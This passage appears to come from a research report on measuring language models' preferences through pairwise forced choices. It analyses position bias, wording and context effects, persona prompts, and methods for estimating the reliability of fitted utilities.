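With these values, wording contributes most to the standard error, and adding pairs or repeats cannot remove its effect. If wording had no effect, the standard error would be 0.15 for 20 pairs with ten answers each and 0.11 for 200 pairs with one answer each. Unlimited repeats of the 20 pairs would not reduce it below 0.11.

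Some deviations do seem specific to particular pairs. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) asked seven open models about every pair in four sets of 50 items, and spread the repeats over four wordings and both orders. If choices come from a single scale with equal noise, and x usually beats y and y usually beats z, then x's win rate over z should be at least as high as either of those win rates. The models broke this rule more than sampling error could explain, even when the wording and order were fixed. In dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, GPT-OSS-20B chose to hit a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman over the athlete.

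The test is less general than Chawla and colleagues suggest, because a Thurstonian model with a separate variance for each item can also break the rule. The horse in the earlier example breaks it this way, beating the kayak slightly more often than not but beating ten dollars less often than the kayak does. Separate variances cannot explain a true cycle like the one with the athlete. More repeats would measure both patterns more precisely but would not make them fit a single scale.

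The choice of new pairs also matters. Mazeika and colleagues report that their method of choosing closely matched pairs gives more accurate utilities than random pairs for the same number of questions. But the choice relies on early, noisy estimates. Jee and Shaw point out that in their version, films that happen to do well early receive more comparisons, so the final ranking could partly depend on those early results. With a short list, new pairs run out. Once Autenrieth had asked about every pair of teaching scenarios, any further question had to be a rewording or a repeat.

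Some pairs are still worth repeating. With only one answer per pair, researchers can't tell whether two surprising results came from chance or from a real departure from the scale, and the test by Chawla and colleagues requires repeated answers. A sensible compromise for training a probe is to use most of the queries on different pairs, in both orders and several wordings, and to repeat a small random subset often enough to estimate the sampling error.

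## Option order and the meaning of always picking A

A forced choice has to list one option first, and many language models tend to pick a particular position or letter whatever the options are. Researchers usually deal with this position bias by asking about each pair in both orders and averaging the results. Averaging stops the bias from favouring either option, but it can make a real preference look like indifference.

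### A term for position

Let Δ be the difference in utility, μx − μy, and let b be the advantage of coming first. The simplest Thurstonian model then becomes

P(x chosen when x is first) = Φ(Δ + b)

P(x chosen when x is second) = Φ(Δ − b)

A negative b means the language model leans towards the second option. Suppose Δ is 0.5, so x would win 69% of the time without position bias. With b = 2, x wins with probability Φ(2.5) = 0.994 when it comes first and Φ(−1.5) = 0.067 when it comes second. The average is 0.530, and a fit to this average alone gives a difference of 0.08 instead of 0.5.

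Averaging gets the direction right, because the better option always wins more than half of the answers overall. It gets the size wrong because the bell curve's tails are flat. When b has already pushed a probability close to 0 or 1, the preference can hardly move it. The same calculation for other values gives these fitted differences:

| True difference Δ | b = 0.5 | b = 1 | b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
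| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 1.79 | 1.41 | 0.67 |

The bias shrinks small utility differences proportionally more than large ones. When b is 2, it shrinks a difference of 0.5 to 15% of its original size and a difference of 2 to 34%, so it distorts the spacing of the utilities as well as their scale.

A researcher can avoid this by converting each order's win rate into a gap before averaging. In the example, the gaps are 2.5 and −1.5. Their average is 0.5, which is Δ, and half the distance between them is 2, which is b. For the kayak from the opening example, the win rates of 90% and 60% convert to gaps of 1.28 and 0.25, so Δ is 0.77, compared with 0.67 from the pooled rate, and b is 0.51.

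Fitting b doesn't recover the information lost to a strong position bias. If Δ is 0.5, b is 2 and the model answers ten times in each order, there is a 47% chance that it picks the first option all 20 times, and the best estimate of Δ from that result is zero. Even if the researcher knows b from other pairs, the standard error of Δ is about 0.56, compared with 0.29 without position bias.

Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, fitted a position term to real choices. Three models chose a hotel room for a user from each of 240 pairs, then chose again with the rooms swapped. The logistic fit had a weight for each room feature and a constant for the room listed second. Dividing the constant by the weight on price gives the position's value in money. For Llama-3.3-70B, being listed first offset about HK$960 of extra cost in one run and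 HK$660 in the other, when room prices ranged from HK$1,600 to HK$3,200. Gemini-3.1-Pro also favoured the first room, but only by about HK$100 and HK$150. GPT-4o favoured the second room by about HK$20 and HK$130, and the smaller figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Reusens and colleagues left four smaller models out of the analysis, partly because of their strong bias towards the first room. One of them, Llama 3.2 3B, always picked the first room, so no statistical method can extract a preference from its answers.

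### The case for indifference

Mazeika and colleagues argue that position bias is often how a model expresses indifference. A model with no preference still has to answer, so it may default to one letter.

The main example Mazeika and colleagues report is a choice between a car and a sum of money. GPT-4o picks the car in both orders when the sum is $1,000, answers "A" in both orders when it is $3,000, and picks the money in both orders when it is $10,000. The content clearly matters, and GPT-4o answers "A" in both orders only near the point where the two options might be about equally attractive. In a few randomly sampled pairs without a clear favourite, GPT-4o often leaned towards "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly towards "B", which fits the idea that each model has its own default.

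They also compared utilities fitted with and without averaging over the two orders. Averaging made the utilities much better at predicting held-out choices across a wide range of models. We'd expect this if always picking "A" means indifference, because averaging turns those answers into a 50–50 split, the correct label for a tie.

Mazeika and colleagues added this argument to their paper after critics pointed to cases in which the order of the options affected the answer more than their content did. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic took this as a sign that the preferences were weak at best, and at worst completely dominated by heuristics unrelated to value. Another commenter replied that order is only one of many sources of variation and the Thurstonian model already includes variation in its σ terms.

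That reply is only partly right. When b is 2, the σ terms can reproduce the average of the two orders only if the noise is 6.6 times its original size for a difference of 0.5, and 3.0 times for a difference of 2. No single amount of noise fits both differences. Position also varies between presentations of the same pair, whereas σ is fixed for each item.

A third participant suggested treating position as part of the outcome, so that "this happens, and it is listed as Option A" would have its own utility. Researchers could then calculate an exchange rate between position and content, like the hotel figures above. But the participant noted that a model may favour "A" in one comparison and "B" in another, which makes this difficult. They later accepted that the indifference argument made a lot of sense. The paper's first author repeated that order effects correspond to indifference, and added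 that the fitted numbers are utilities that explain a model's choices well, not "the" utilities of the model.

The published averages limit how far the critics' stronger claim can apply to GPT-4o. Mazeika and colleagues define confidence as the share of answers that go to the preferred option in a pair, and GPT-4o's average confidence is 90.3%. If position alone decides a pair, its confidence is 50% after averaging over both orders. Even if every other pair had a confidence of 100%, pairs decided by position could make up at most 19% of the total. So position can't decide most of GPT-4o's choices, though it may well decide most of the close ones. Smaller models are less confident, so this limit is looser for them.

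### What the better fit shows

The improvement from averaging is good evidence that the choices reflect a stable preference that doesn't depend on position, because averaging would not make answers without one predictable. When Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to a simulated model that answered at random, the utilities predicted 50.3% of held-out choices, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4o.

A better fit from using both orders is much weaker evidence that the order-dependent pairs are ties. Suppose the model prefers x by 0.5 in every pair, and its bias toward the first option, b, is 2. If the researcher shows each pair ten times in one randomly chosen order, the first option wins nearly every pair, and utilities can predict the winner only about half the time. If the researcher instead collects ten answers in each order, 49% of pairs end in an exact tie, and x wins 94% of the rest. The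 fit improves a lot, even though the model isn't indifferent about any pair.

The car example has the same ambiguity. A model will answer "A" almost every time whenever the preference is much weaker than the bias, not only when the preference is zero. If Δ for the money against the car were −4 at $1,000, 0.5 at $3,000 and 4 at $10,000, a bias of 2 would typically produce all three reported patterns.

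Smaller steps in the price would help decide between the two explanations. If GPT-4o also always answered "A" at $3,500, it couldn't be exactly indifferent in both cases, provided that it prefers $3,500 to $3,000. The wider the range of prices at which it always answers "A", the more preferences its default to that letter must be masking.

Mazeika and colleagues say that all that matters is whether the preferences reach high accuracy after averaging. High accuracy may be enough for predicting which option usually wins, but it is weak evidence of whether averaging has shrunk the small differences that a probe is trained to reproduce.

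### Preferences that position can reverse

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, looked for real preferences behind order-dependent answers. They asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to choose between CVs for a job and between paint colours for a child's room. The items had four levels of quality, and each comparison used two items of the same level. For the colours, they picked pairs in which neither option was a consistent favourite, and asked about each pair 50 times in each order at several temperatures.

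At temperature 0, the three models chose the colour in the same position at least 98% of the time in all twelve pairs (one pair for each model and level). At temperature 1, eight of the twelve pairs showed a statistically significant preference for one colour. If choosing by position meant that the models were indifferent, all twelve pairs would be ties, and a test at the 5% level would be expected to find fewer than one such preference. In one of the CV comparisons, the models chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other.

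The position term explains why temperature matters so much. For one-letter answers, lowering the temperature multiplies Δ and b by the same factor. At temperature 0, the larger of the two determines the answer, so x wins in both orders only if Δ is greater than b. At higher temperatures, the smaller one also affects how often each option is chosen. In an example from Yin and colleagues, two options have utilities of 5 and 5.1, and the first position adds 0.2. Without noise, whichever option comes first always wins. With random noise of up to 0.4 in either direction, the better option wins 87.5% of the time when it comes first and 37.5% when it comes second, or 62.5% across both orders.

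Yin and colleagues use this contrast to sort preferences into three kinds. A preference is robust if the same option wins in both orders at temperature 0 and wins more than half the time at temperature 1. It is fragile if the model picks the same position in both orders at temperature 0 but favours one option more than half the time at temperature 1. The model counts as indifferent if it picks the same position in both orders at temperature 0 and the options split evenly at temperature 1. A very weak fragile preference is hard to tell from indifference, so the four colour pairs without a significant result could be either.

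The result shows that constant answers don't always mean indifference, but it doesn't show how often they hide a preference. It comes from three small models from 2024, tested on colour pairs chosen to be close. *Utility Engineering* also samples at temperature 1 in most of its experiments, which makes fragile preferences easier to see than at temperature 0.

### Why one constant is not enough

Fitting b works if the bias is the same for every pair, but Yin and colleagues found that it varies with the quality of the options. The models tended to pick the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, but they switched at different quality levels. For colours, GPT-4o-mini favoured the first position in the top two levels, Claude 3 Haiku only in the top one, and Llama 3 8B in the top three.

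Suppose that b is 1.5 for pairs of good items and −1.5 for pairs of poor ones, with equal numbers of each. A fit with one constant would put b at about zero, which would make it look as if there were no position bias, and would shrink a difference of 0.5 to 0.17 in both groups. A researcher could instead let b depend on the average utility of the pair, or estimate it separately for each pair. Separate estimates need many answers per pair, and they fail if those answers are unanimous.

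A worse problem arises if position affects the two items in a pair differently. Yin and colleagues suggest, as an explanation of their results, that models may judge options against an implicit standard, inflating those above it and penalizing those below it. Suppose a good item x gains 1 when listed first, a poor item y loses 1 when listed first, and the true difference is again 0.5. The advantage of x is then 1.5 in both orders, because x gains 1 when it comes first and y loses 1 when it comes first. The two orders agree and the fitted b is zero, but the fitted difference is three times the true one. This error could not be detected from the choices, and it would recur in every measurement run, so a probe could learn to predict it. It is not known whether this happens, because the study compared only items of similar quality.

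The direction of the bias can also depend on how the model has to answer. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of models that change their answers to agree with the user, found mostly small order effects, with GPT-5-mini as the main exception. GPT-5-mini favoured the first option by 15.8 percentage points when it restated its view in its own words, but favoured the last option by 12.9 points in a forced choice and by 23.3 points in yes-or-no questions. Columbia Business School, however, describes a study by Melanie Brucks and Olivier Toubia in which models consistently favoured the first option, whatever the labels or the framing of the question. Researchers should therefore estimate b for their own model and template rather than use a value from another study.

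### Both orders or one at random

Gilg and colleagues measure utilities by showing each pair in only one order, picked at random. Position is then unrelated to the content of the tasks on average, so no task benefits systematically from being listed first. But with 15 comparisons, the number in the earlier report on the project, about 30% of tasks would by chance come first at least ten times or at most five times. Random assignment therefore turns a constant position bias into noise, and it also shrinks the differences in the same way as averaging.

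The loss of precision depends on how strong the bias is. The table below gives the standard error of a task's utility from 15 answers, each about a different rival, if b is constant and the rivals are equally attractive and have known utilities. The errors are on the scale of the true utilities, after correcting for shrinkage.

| Position bias b | One random order, b not fitted | Answers split evenly between orders |
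|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 2.39 | 0.71 |

A mild bias hardly matters, and asking about each pair in only one order lets the same number of questions cover more pairs. With a strong bias, ignoring the order wastes most of the information. If the researchers have recorded which task came first, they can easily correct for the bias by adding a known constant b to the fit, which brings the errors in the middle column down to those in the right-hand column.

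Showing each pair in both orders still has the advantage of revealing which pairs depend on order. With one order per pair, a researcher can estimate the average bias from how often the first task wins, but can't tell whether a particular win was due to the task itself or its position.

### Position in the activations

Gilg and colleagues also found signs that Gemma-3-27B represents the position of its choice separately from the task it prefers. They used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another to see whether the output changes. They took two prompts that listed the same tasks in opposite orders and copied the activations at the end of the user's turn from one into the other. If those activations contain the choice, the model should switch to the other task.

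Across 9,611 prompts, copying the activations at all layers at once switched the choice 56.9% of the time. The effect of copying one layer at a time was close to zero up to layer 24, stayed above half from layer 28 to layer 34, and disappeared at layer 35.

Gilg and colleagues varied the receiving prompt in a smaller experiment with 200 source prompts to find out what the activations contained. When the receiving prompt had the same two tasks, the patch switched the choice about 84% of the time. With two unrelated tasks, neither of them the one the model had originally preferred, the patch still switched the choice about 31% of the time. They interpret the 31% as a positional component, roughly an instruction to pick whatever is in a given slot, and the other 53 percentage points as a component tied to the task's identity. Renaming the options from Task A and Task B to Task 1 and Task 2 lowered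 the rate only from 84% to about 75%, so the signal mostly doesn't depend on the letters.

The researchers call this evidence tentative. Some of the 31% could come from the disturbance of inserting activations from a different prompt, and ruling that out would need a separate control. A positional component also differs from position bias, since even an unbiased model has to locate its preferred task before it can name it.

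The positional component matters less for the preference probe because the probe reads activations only from single-task prompts. Activations from two-task prompts would contain both the preference and positional signals, so a probe trained on them could predict the model's answer partly from the slot the model was about to name.

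## Wording, context and persona

Showing each pair of items in both orders reveals the effect of order. Checking whether the prompt's wording favours certain items requires a different prompt, but many studies collect every choice with a single template.

A new prompt can shift the fitted utilities by introducing measurement error or by changing the true utilities. If a researcher asks about the kayak and the cloud storage account with "Which would you choose?" instead of "Which would you prefer?", the intended question is the same, so any shift is measurement error. Putting an unrelated bug report before the question shouldn't change the utilities either. But if the researcher adds "You are afraid of water", the kayak's true utility μ may well fall, and labels that stayed the same would then be wrong.

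Which case applies depends on whether the added text gives the model a reason to prefer something else, and people can disagree about that. The form of the text isn't enough to decide, since researchers have put both "You are a helpful assistant" and "You are Joe Biden" in front of the same kind of question.

### Rewording the question

Mazeika and colleagues reworded their questions in four ways for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini:

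- translating the questions and outcomes into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish
- changing the capitals, punctuation and spacing, and adding typing errors
- rephrasing the question itself
- replacing the labels A and B with pairs such as Red and Blue, 1 and 2, or X and Y

They fitted new utilities for each version and calculated the Pearson correlation between the utilities of each pair of versions. As a baseline, they included random utilities drawn from a normal distribution. They report strong agreement for both models in all four tests.

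That baseline is easy to beat, because unrelated utilities have a correlation of about zero. Comparing two runs with identical wording would be more useful, because it would show how much disagreement comes from sampling alone. The outcomes also range from an asteroid strike to a free apartment, and a change of punctuation is unlikely to reverse preferences that strong. The tests cover only two models from one developer, so they are weak evidence about the Gemma and Qwen models that Gilg and colleagues probed.

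Jee and Shaw asked four large models to choose between two films using three wordings: which they preferred, which they liked more, and which was closer to their taste. Each wording had 4,000 comparisons. The average rank correlation between wordings was 0.843 to 0.884, depending on the model. Repeated runs with one wording gave correlations of 0.831 to 0.925 across their eight models, so switching between these three wordings seems to have changed the rankings little more than running the same wording again.

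A fourth wording asked which film the model would recommend to a general audience, and its rankings had a correlation of only about 0.26 to 0.31 with the others. A person can love a film and still not recommend it to everyone, so the low correlation reflects a different question rather than measurement error. A small change of wording can easily change the question. "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" in *Utility Engineering* and "Choose one and complete it" in *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* may also pose different questions.

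Wording seems to matter more when the model has little reason to prefer either option. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) compared 50 prompts on choices between items such as names or cities, and found that individual preferences could appear under one prompt and disappear under another. Some of these effects carried over between sets of items. For example, a prompt that produced a preference for the first option among names was likely to do the same among cities.

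### Context with and without a purpose

Mazeika and colleagues also placed their questions after long software engineering logs, each containing a bug description, part of a code base and a proposed fix. The utilities again agreed closely with those from the bare question. They also tracked the utilities of seven randomly chosen outcomes as the log grew over ten steps, and described the drift as minimal. For GPT-4o-mini, the lines of best fit had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07. If these slopes are per step, the steepest is a change of about 0.6 over the whole log, on a scale from about −3 to 3. That would be small for most pairs of outcomes but could matter for outcomes with similar utilities.

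Gilg and colleagues checked whether leaving out a persona prompt was itself an unusual condition. They measured Gemma-3-27B's utilities for 200 tasks with "You are a helpful assistant" at the start, and these correlated at 0.975 with the utilities measured without it. If the two sets are equally noisy, differences between them, including sampling error, account for only 2.5% of the variance. But this is about the mildest test possible, because the sentence describes the role the model was already trained to play and the rest of the template stayed the same.

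Trhlik and colleagues had models choose between outcomes as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. A fifth, neutral condition had no such task. They tested five models, from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 50 outcomes. Each model compared every pair of outcomes ten times in each order in each context, and could reason before answering. The researchers fitted separate Thurstonian utilities for each context.

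The rankings from different contexts had an average correlation of 0.96. Even at that correlation, items in a ranking of 50 typically shift by about four places (root mean square). On average, 61% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. The five contexts form ten pairs, so each outcome had ten chances to change. When every pair is counted separately, 22% of the differences in rank were significant.

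Agreement was weaker within some groups of outcomes. For outcomes about saving human lives in different regions, the average correlation was 0.88, or 0.71 when counting only each model's least similar pair of contexts. Some changes affect conclusions people might care about. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

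Trhlik and colleagues also calculated exchange rates by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, with the utility of "no change" fixed at zero. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest of the five exchange rates was 2.47 times the smallest. Sampling error would produce some spread even if context had no effect. With 980 independent answers per outcome, each utility, including that of "no change", would have a standard error of roughly 0.05. For two outcomes with utilities of 0.5 and 1.0, chance alone would then make the largest of five ratios about 1.3 times the smallest. Sampling error is therefore unlikely to explain the median, but it could explain some of the most extreme ratios, where one of the utilities is close to zero.

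In the test of country rankings that included temperature, changing the context had a significant effect on Llama-3.3-70B in 22 of 60 comparisons (37%), and rewording did in 3 of 30 (10%). The size of the difference is uncertain because there were so few rewording comparisons. If they are independent, the underlying rate for rewording could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

These shifts count as error for someone who wants one set of utilities for the model in every setting, but someone who wants to predict its choices in Reddit posts should keep the Reddit shift in the labels. A model that is writing a Reddit post might choose whatever such a post would be likely to argue. Trhlik and colleagues leave open whether the context changes the model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects. The neutral condition, which asks the bare question, isn't a natural reference point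 either, since it differed from the other conditions more than any context except Reddit did.

### Instructions that change the preference

A persona prompt is an instruction to answer as someone else, so low agreement with the default utilities is often the intended result. When Mazeika and colleagues had a model answer as various American politicians, the utilities for Bernie Sanders correlated at 0.98 with those for Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and at 0.13 with those for Donald Trump.

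The earlier report by Gilg used prompts that state a new preference directly, such as a passion for cheese. The utilities fitted under these prompts had a correlation of just 0.11 with the default ones. Noise can't fully explain this low correlation, because a probe trained on the default utilities predicted the new ones with a correlation of 0.63. The default and new utilities agreed better when the tasks combined a subject with an unrelated type of work, such as a maths problem about cheese, apparently because the model kept its preference for maths.

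Gilg and colleagues measured utilities for the default assistant and six personas on all 6,000 tasks. Correlations between these sets of utilities ranged from −0.27, for a slacker and an evil persona, to 0.51, for a mathematician and a strategist. The researchers deliberately chose personas that differed. They grouped a larger set by measured utilities, took one persona from each group, and treated two personas as redundant if their correlation was above 0.75. The reported correlations therefore don't measure how far a typical persona prompt moves preferences.

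A label measured for the default assistant can be very accurate and still be wrong for the evil persona, because each persona has its own true utilities. Each measurement of those utilities has its own errors. A model may also drop the persona it was given. When asked what makes a meaningful life, Gemma refused to play the evil persona and answered as a harmless assistant. If the same thing happens in some of the forced choices, the fitted utilities mix two sets of preferences.

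A persona prompt may change a model's preferences or just get the model to comply. Gilg and colleagues argue against simple compliance, using prompts that combine a liking with a conflicting dislike. "You love math; you find cheese tedious" contains no instruction for a maths problem about cheese, yet the probe's scores still followed the model's choices. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out every explanation based on instruction-following.

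### Why the results differ

Survey research is less reassuring than *Utility Engineering*. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) examined surveys that measure how closely a language model's answers match those of a particular culture. They tested whether the result reflects the model or the survey's design, whether agreement on a few issues predicts agreement on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a culture. They found significant limitations in these methods and called for systematic robustness checks. Jee and Shaw cite the study as evidence that scores from such surveys are highly unstable across formats and phrasings.

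Part of the difference may come from the answer format. Surveys often use ratings, which are consistent only if the model uses the scale the same way every time, while a forced choice only requires the model to pick the option it ranks higher. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gives some support to this explanation. It used five versions of each prompt, written by five different language models, and found that wording moderately affected questionnaire scores but had very little effect on decisions in concrete scenarios.

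However, its measure of stability is the standard deviation across wordings divided by the average score, which can make wording look less important than it is. Suppose several values have an average score of 50, their true scores have a standard deviation of 2, and each wording moves each score independently by about 1. The measure would be only 2%, but wording would account for a fifth of the variance among the scores.

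A fitted utility combines answers about many pairs, so changes in single answers can partly cancel out. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compared five templates with different framings, labels and option orders. The trend it studied remained visible across several of them, although the measured agreement with human values depended somewhat on the template.

But the most important difference is probably what the researchers changed. A software log gives the model no reason to prefer a kayak, while a request for a Reddit post can affect which answer seems appropriate. Trhlik and colleagues also let the model reason, which might have strengthened this effect, but reasoning can't be the only cause because they found the same broad patterns when the model answered with a single token.

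### Separating items from templates

To find out how much the template matters, researchers can measure the same items with several templates and divide the variance of the fitted utilities into parts:

μ̂ = overall average + item + template + item-by-template + residual

The item part is the part of an item's utility that stays the same across all templates. The template part is a shift that a template gives to every item equally. The item-by-template part is a shift that a particular template gives to a particular item, as when one wording always favours the kayak. The residual is random error, which changes from run to run.

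The template part usually disappears for fitted utilities because each fit sets its own zero. Each fit also has its own unit, so researchers should put the sets of utilities on the same scale before comparing them. Otherwise, a difference in scale will show up as an item-by-template effect, even though it doesn't change the correlation between them.

Here is an invented example, with a total variance of 1:

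| Part of the variance | Size | Recurs with the same template | Recurs with a new template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
| Item-by-template | 0.24 | Yes | No |
| Residual | 0.06 | No | No |

Two runs with the same template share the item and item-by-template parts, so their expected correlation is 0.94. Runs with different templates share only the item part, which lowers the expected correlation to 0.70. The earlier report also found a correlation of 0.94 across repeated runs with one template, but that correlation would be the same whether the item-by-template part was 0.24 or zero.

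In this example, collecting unlimited answers would raise the correlation between two templates only to 0.70/0.94, or 0.74. Splitting the original number of answers among five templates would reduce the item-by-template part to 0.24/5, or about 0.05. The expected correlation with a similar measurement using five new templates would then be 0.87.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, provide real data of this kind. They added sales messages to one of two similar products and raised its price until GPT-4o chose it only half the time. They repeated the measurement with four wordings of the instruction. The table shows how much more expensive the product could be, in percent:

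| Message | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A popular choice | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Over 1,000 customers | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Best-selling, over 10,000 customers | 12.0 | 17.7 | 10.2 | 16.7 |
| Number one, over 100,000 customers | 20.0 | 22.1 | 16.4 | 24.7 |
| 9 out of 10 buyers keep it | 17.2 | 14.0 | 15.0 | 19.3 |
| Neutral sentence | 2.8 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

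In a standard two-way analysis of these published figures, messages account for about 93% of the variance and wordings for 2%. The other 5% is message-by-wording interaction and residual error, which can't be separated because the table has only one estimate for each combination. The expected correlation between two wordings is therefore about 0.95, but most of that comes from the gap between three strong messages and three weak ones. The same calculation for the three strong messages alone gives about 0.68, although three messages are too few for a precise estimate. Two of the strong messages also swap ranks under the second wording.

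Any published share of variance also depends on the range of items. In *EconEvals* (2025), the choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in a score from a test of patience, and the version of the prompt explained 0.31%. The six models are the equivalent of items here, and their scores must have differed a great deal. The 36 versions of the prompt differed only in the human names they contained, so the result does not measure the effect of rewording the question.

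The reliability within a template, 0.94 in the invented example, is the right measure for claims about how a model chooses under that template, while claims about the model's preferences in general need the reliability across templates, 0.70. The templates also have to cover the situations the claim is about. For instance, agreement among five paraphrases is not evidence that the utilities would be the same in a Reddit post.

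Using several templates would also reduce the effect of template bias on a probe's score, but not the effect of features they all share. For example, the templates in *Utility Engineering*, the film study and the two reports by Gilg all force a choice, so even perfect agreement between templates wouldn't show how often the model would have said it had no preference.

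## Measuring reliability by repeating the measurement

The most direct way to estimate reliability is to measure the same items twice and correlate the two sets of fitted utilities. If the two runs are equally noisy and their random errors are unrelated, this correlation equals the reliability without squaring. The covariance between the runs is then the variance of μ + s, and dividing it by the product of their standard deviations gives that variance as a share of the total. Because a second run doubles the number of measurements, researchers often estimate the error from a single run.

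### What each method counts as error

The methods differ in what they allow to vary. Anything that stays the same looks like preference.

| Method | Counts as error | Counts as preference |
|---|---|---|
| Standard errors from the fit | Randomness of single answers, if the noise model is right | Everything else |
| Resampling single answers | Randomness of single answers | Pair-specific deviations, order, wording |
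| Two halves with different pairs | Randomness, pair-specific deviations | Wording |
| New run, same pairs and orders | Randomness of single answers | Pair-specific deviations, order, wording |
| New run, new pairs and orders | Randomness, pair-specific deviations, order | Wording |
| New run, new pairs, orders and wording | All of these | Anything the wordings share, such as the forced choice |

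To use two halves, a researcher splits the pairs at random, fits each half separately and correlates the results. Each half contains only half the data, so this correlation is lower than the reliability of the full set. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for that:

reliability of the full set = 2r / (1 + r)

A correlation of 0.89 between halves implies a reliability of 0.94 for the full data under the Spearman-Brown formula. The formula assumes that halving the data doubles the error variance, which is doubtful when each task has only about 15 comparisons. A task that wins 80% of the time has a 21% chance of winning all seven comparisons in its half, and its fitted utility then depends mostly on the penalty.

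Bootstrapping draws comparisons at random from the recorded ones, with replacement, until the new dataset is as large as the original. The researcher refits the utilities to the new dataset, repeats the process a few hundred times and checks how much each item's utility varies. Drawing single answers treats ten identical answers to one prompt as ten independent pieces of evidence. Drawing whole pairs, each with all its answers, also captures deviations specific to a pair. Neither version helps estimate the uncertainty in an undefeated item's utility, because the item wins every comparison in every resample.

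The cheapest method uses the standard errors from the fit. If V is the variance of the fitted utilities and M is the average of their squared standard errors, then

reliability index = (V − M) / V

This index is common in comparative judgement, a form of educational assessment in which teachers compare two pieces of student work at a time and a computer fits a scale to their choices. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) describes a trial in which 28 judges compared 357 design portfolios. The fitted scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical standard error of 0.67, so the index was 0.95.

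*On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) contrasts this index with the squared correlation between fitted and true values, which researchers can calculate only in simulations. The paper recommends 41 comparisons per item, although the number depends partly on how many items there are and how much they differ. The index can also work well on real data. Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues (2026), in *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model*, cite an analysis of 26 assessments in which the index closely matched the agreement between two halves of the judges.

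### Why held-out accuracy answers a different question

Accuracy on held-out choices depends on how far apart the items are as well as on the errors in their utilities. This table extends the earlier calculation for random pairs, in which the true utilities had a standard deviation of 1.5, to other spreads:

| Standard deviation of true utilities | Reliability | Choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 69% |
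| 1.5 | 0.94 | 84% |
| 3.0 | 0.80 | 84% |

The first two sets of labels are equally reliable but differ by 15 percentage points in accuracy. The last two have the same accuracy, although the share of random error in the last set is more than three times as large. A researcher therefore can't calculate reliability from accuracy without knowing the spread of the utilities.

### Choosing close pairs

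The earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, selects pairs in the same way as *Utility Engineering*, favouring items that have similar estimated utilities and few comparisons so far. In a logistic model, the information in one answer is p(1 − p), where p is the probability that x wins. This is 0.25 when the two items are equally likely to win, 0.22 when x wins two times in three, and 0.01 when x wins 99% of the time. Favouring items with few comparisons keeps the method from using all its comparisons on one crowded part of the scale.

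Actively selecting close pairs also lowers accuracy. For labels with a standard error of 0.4 and true utilities with a standard deviation of 1.5, pairs with equal fitted utilities still differ in true utility by about 0.55 (root mean square). The fitted utilities predict the winner of these pairs only 50% of the time. Even the true utilities would predict only 66% of single answers, compared with 86% for random pairs. Accuracies on actively selected pairs and random pairs therefore aren't comparable. The probe in the earlier report has a choice accuracy of 77%, and how good that is depends on how close the tested pairs were.

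### How close pairs can inflate the index

Adaptive selection can also make a reliability index misleadingly high. Suppose that 100 items are equally good and every choice is a coin toss. In the first round, 50 items win and 50 lose. After that, first-round winners and losers are never compared with each other again. The winners won all 50 of the comparisons that were made, so a maximum-likelihood fit without a penalty puts an infinite gap between the two groups, however many rounds follow.

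With random pairing, about half of the comparisons in the next 19 rounds would be between the groups, and the first-round winners would win about half of those. Over all 20 rounds, they would win about 55% of the comparisons between groups, which gives a gap of only 0.12. If one later comparison in ten were between the groups, the gap would be 0.45. Real adaptive methods regroup the items as results come in, so they never separate the items this completely, but the same process can happen at every level of the scale. The index counts the resulting spread as true variance, and the usual standard errors don't account for earlier results determining the later pairs.

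In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) simulated adaptive selection and obtained a reliability index above 0.8 from random data, which contain no true differences. In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) looked for the same effect in real judgements of English essays. The adaptive study's index was 0.97, but it dropped to 0.82 when they used comparisons of every possible pair within a subset of the essays to measure the inflation. A separate study without adaptive selection had an index of 0.70, yet its scale agreed slightly better with examiners' marks.

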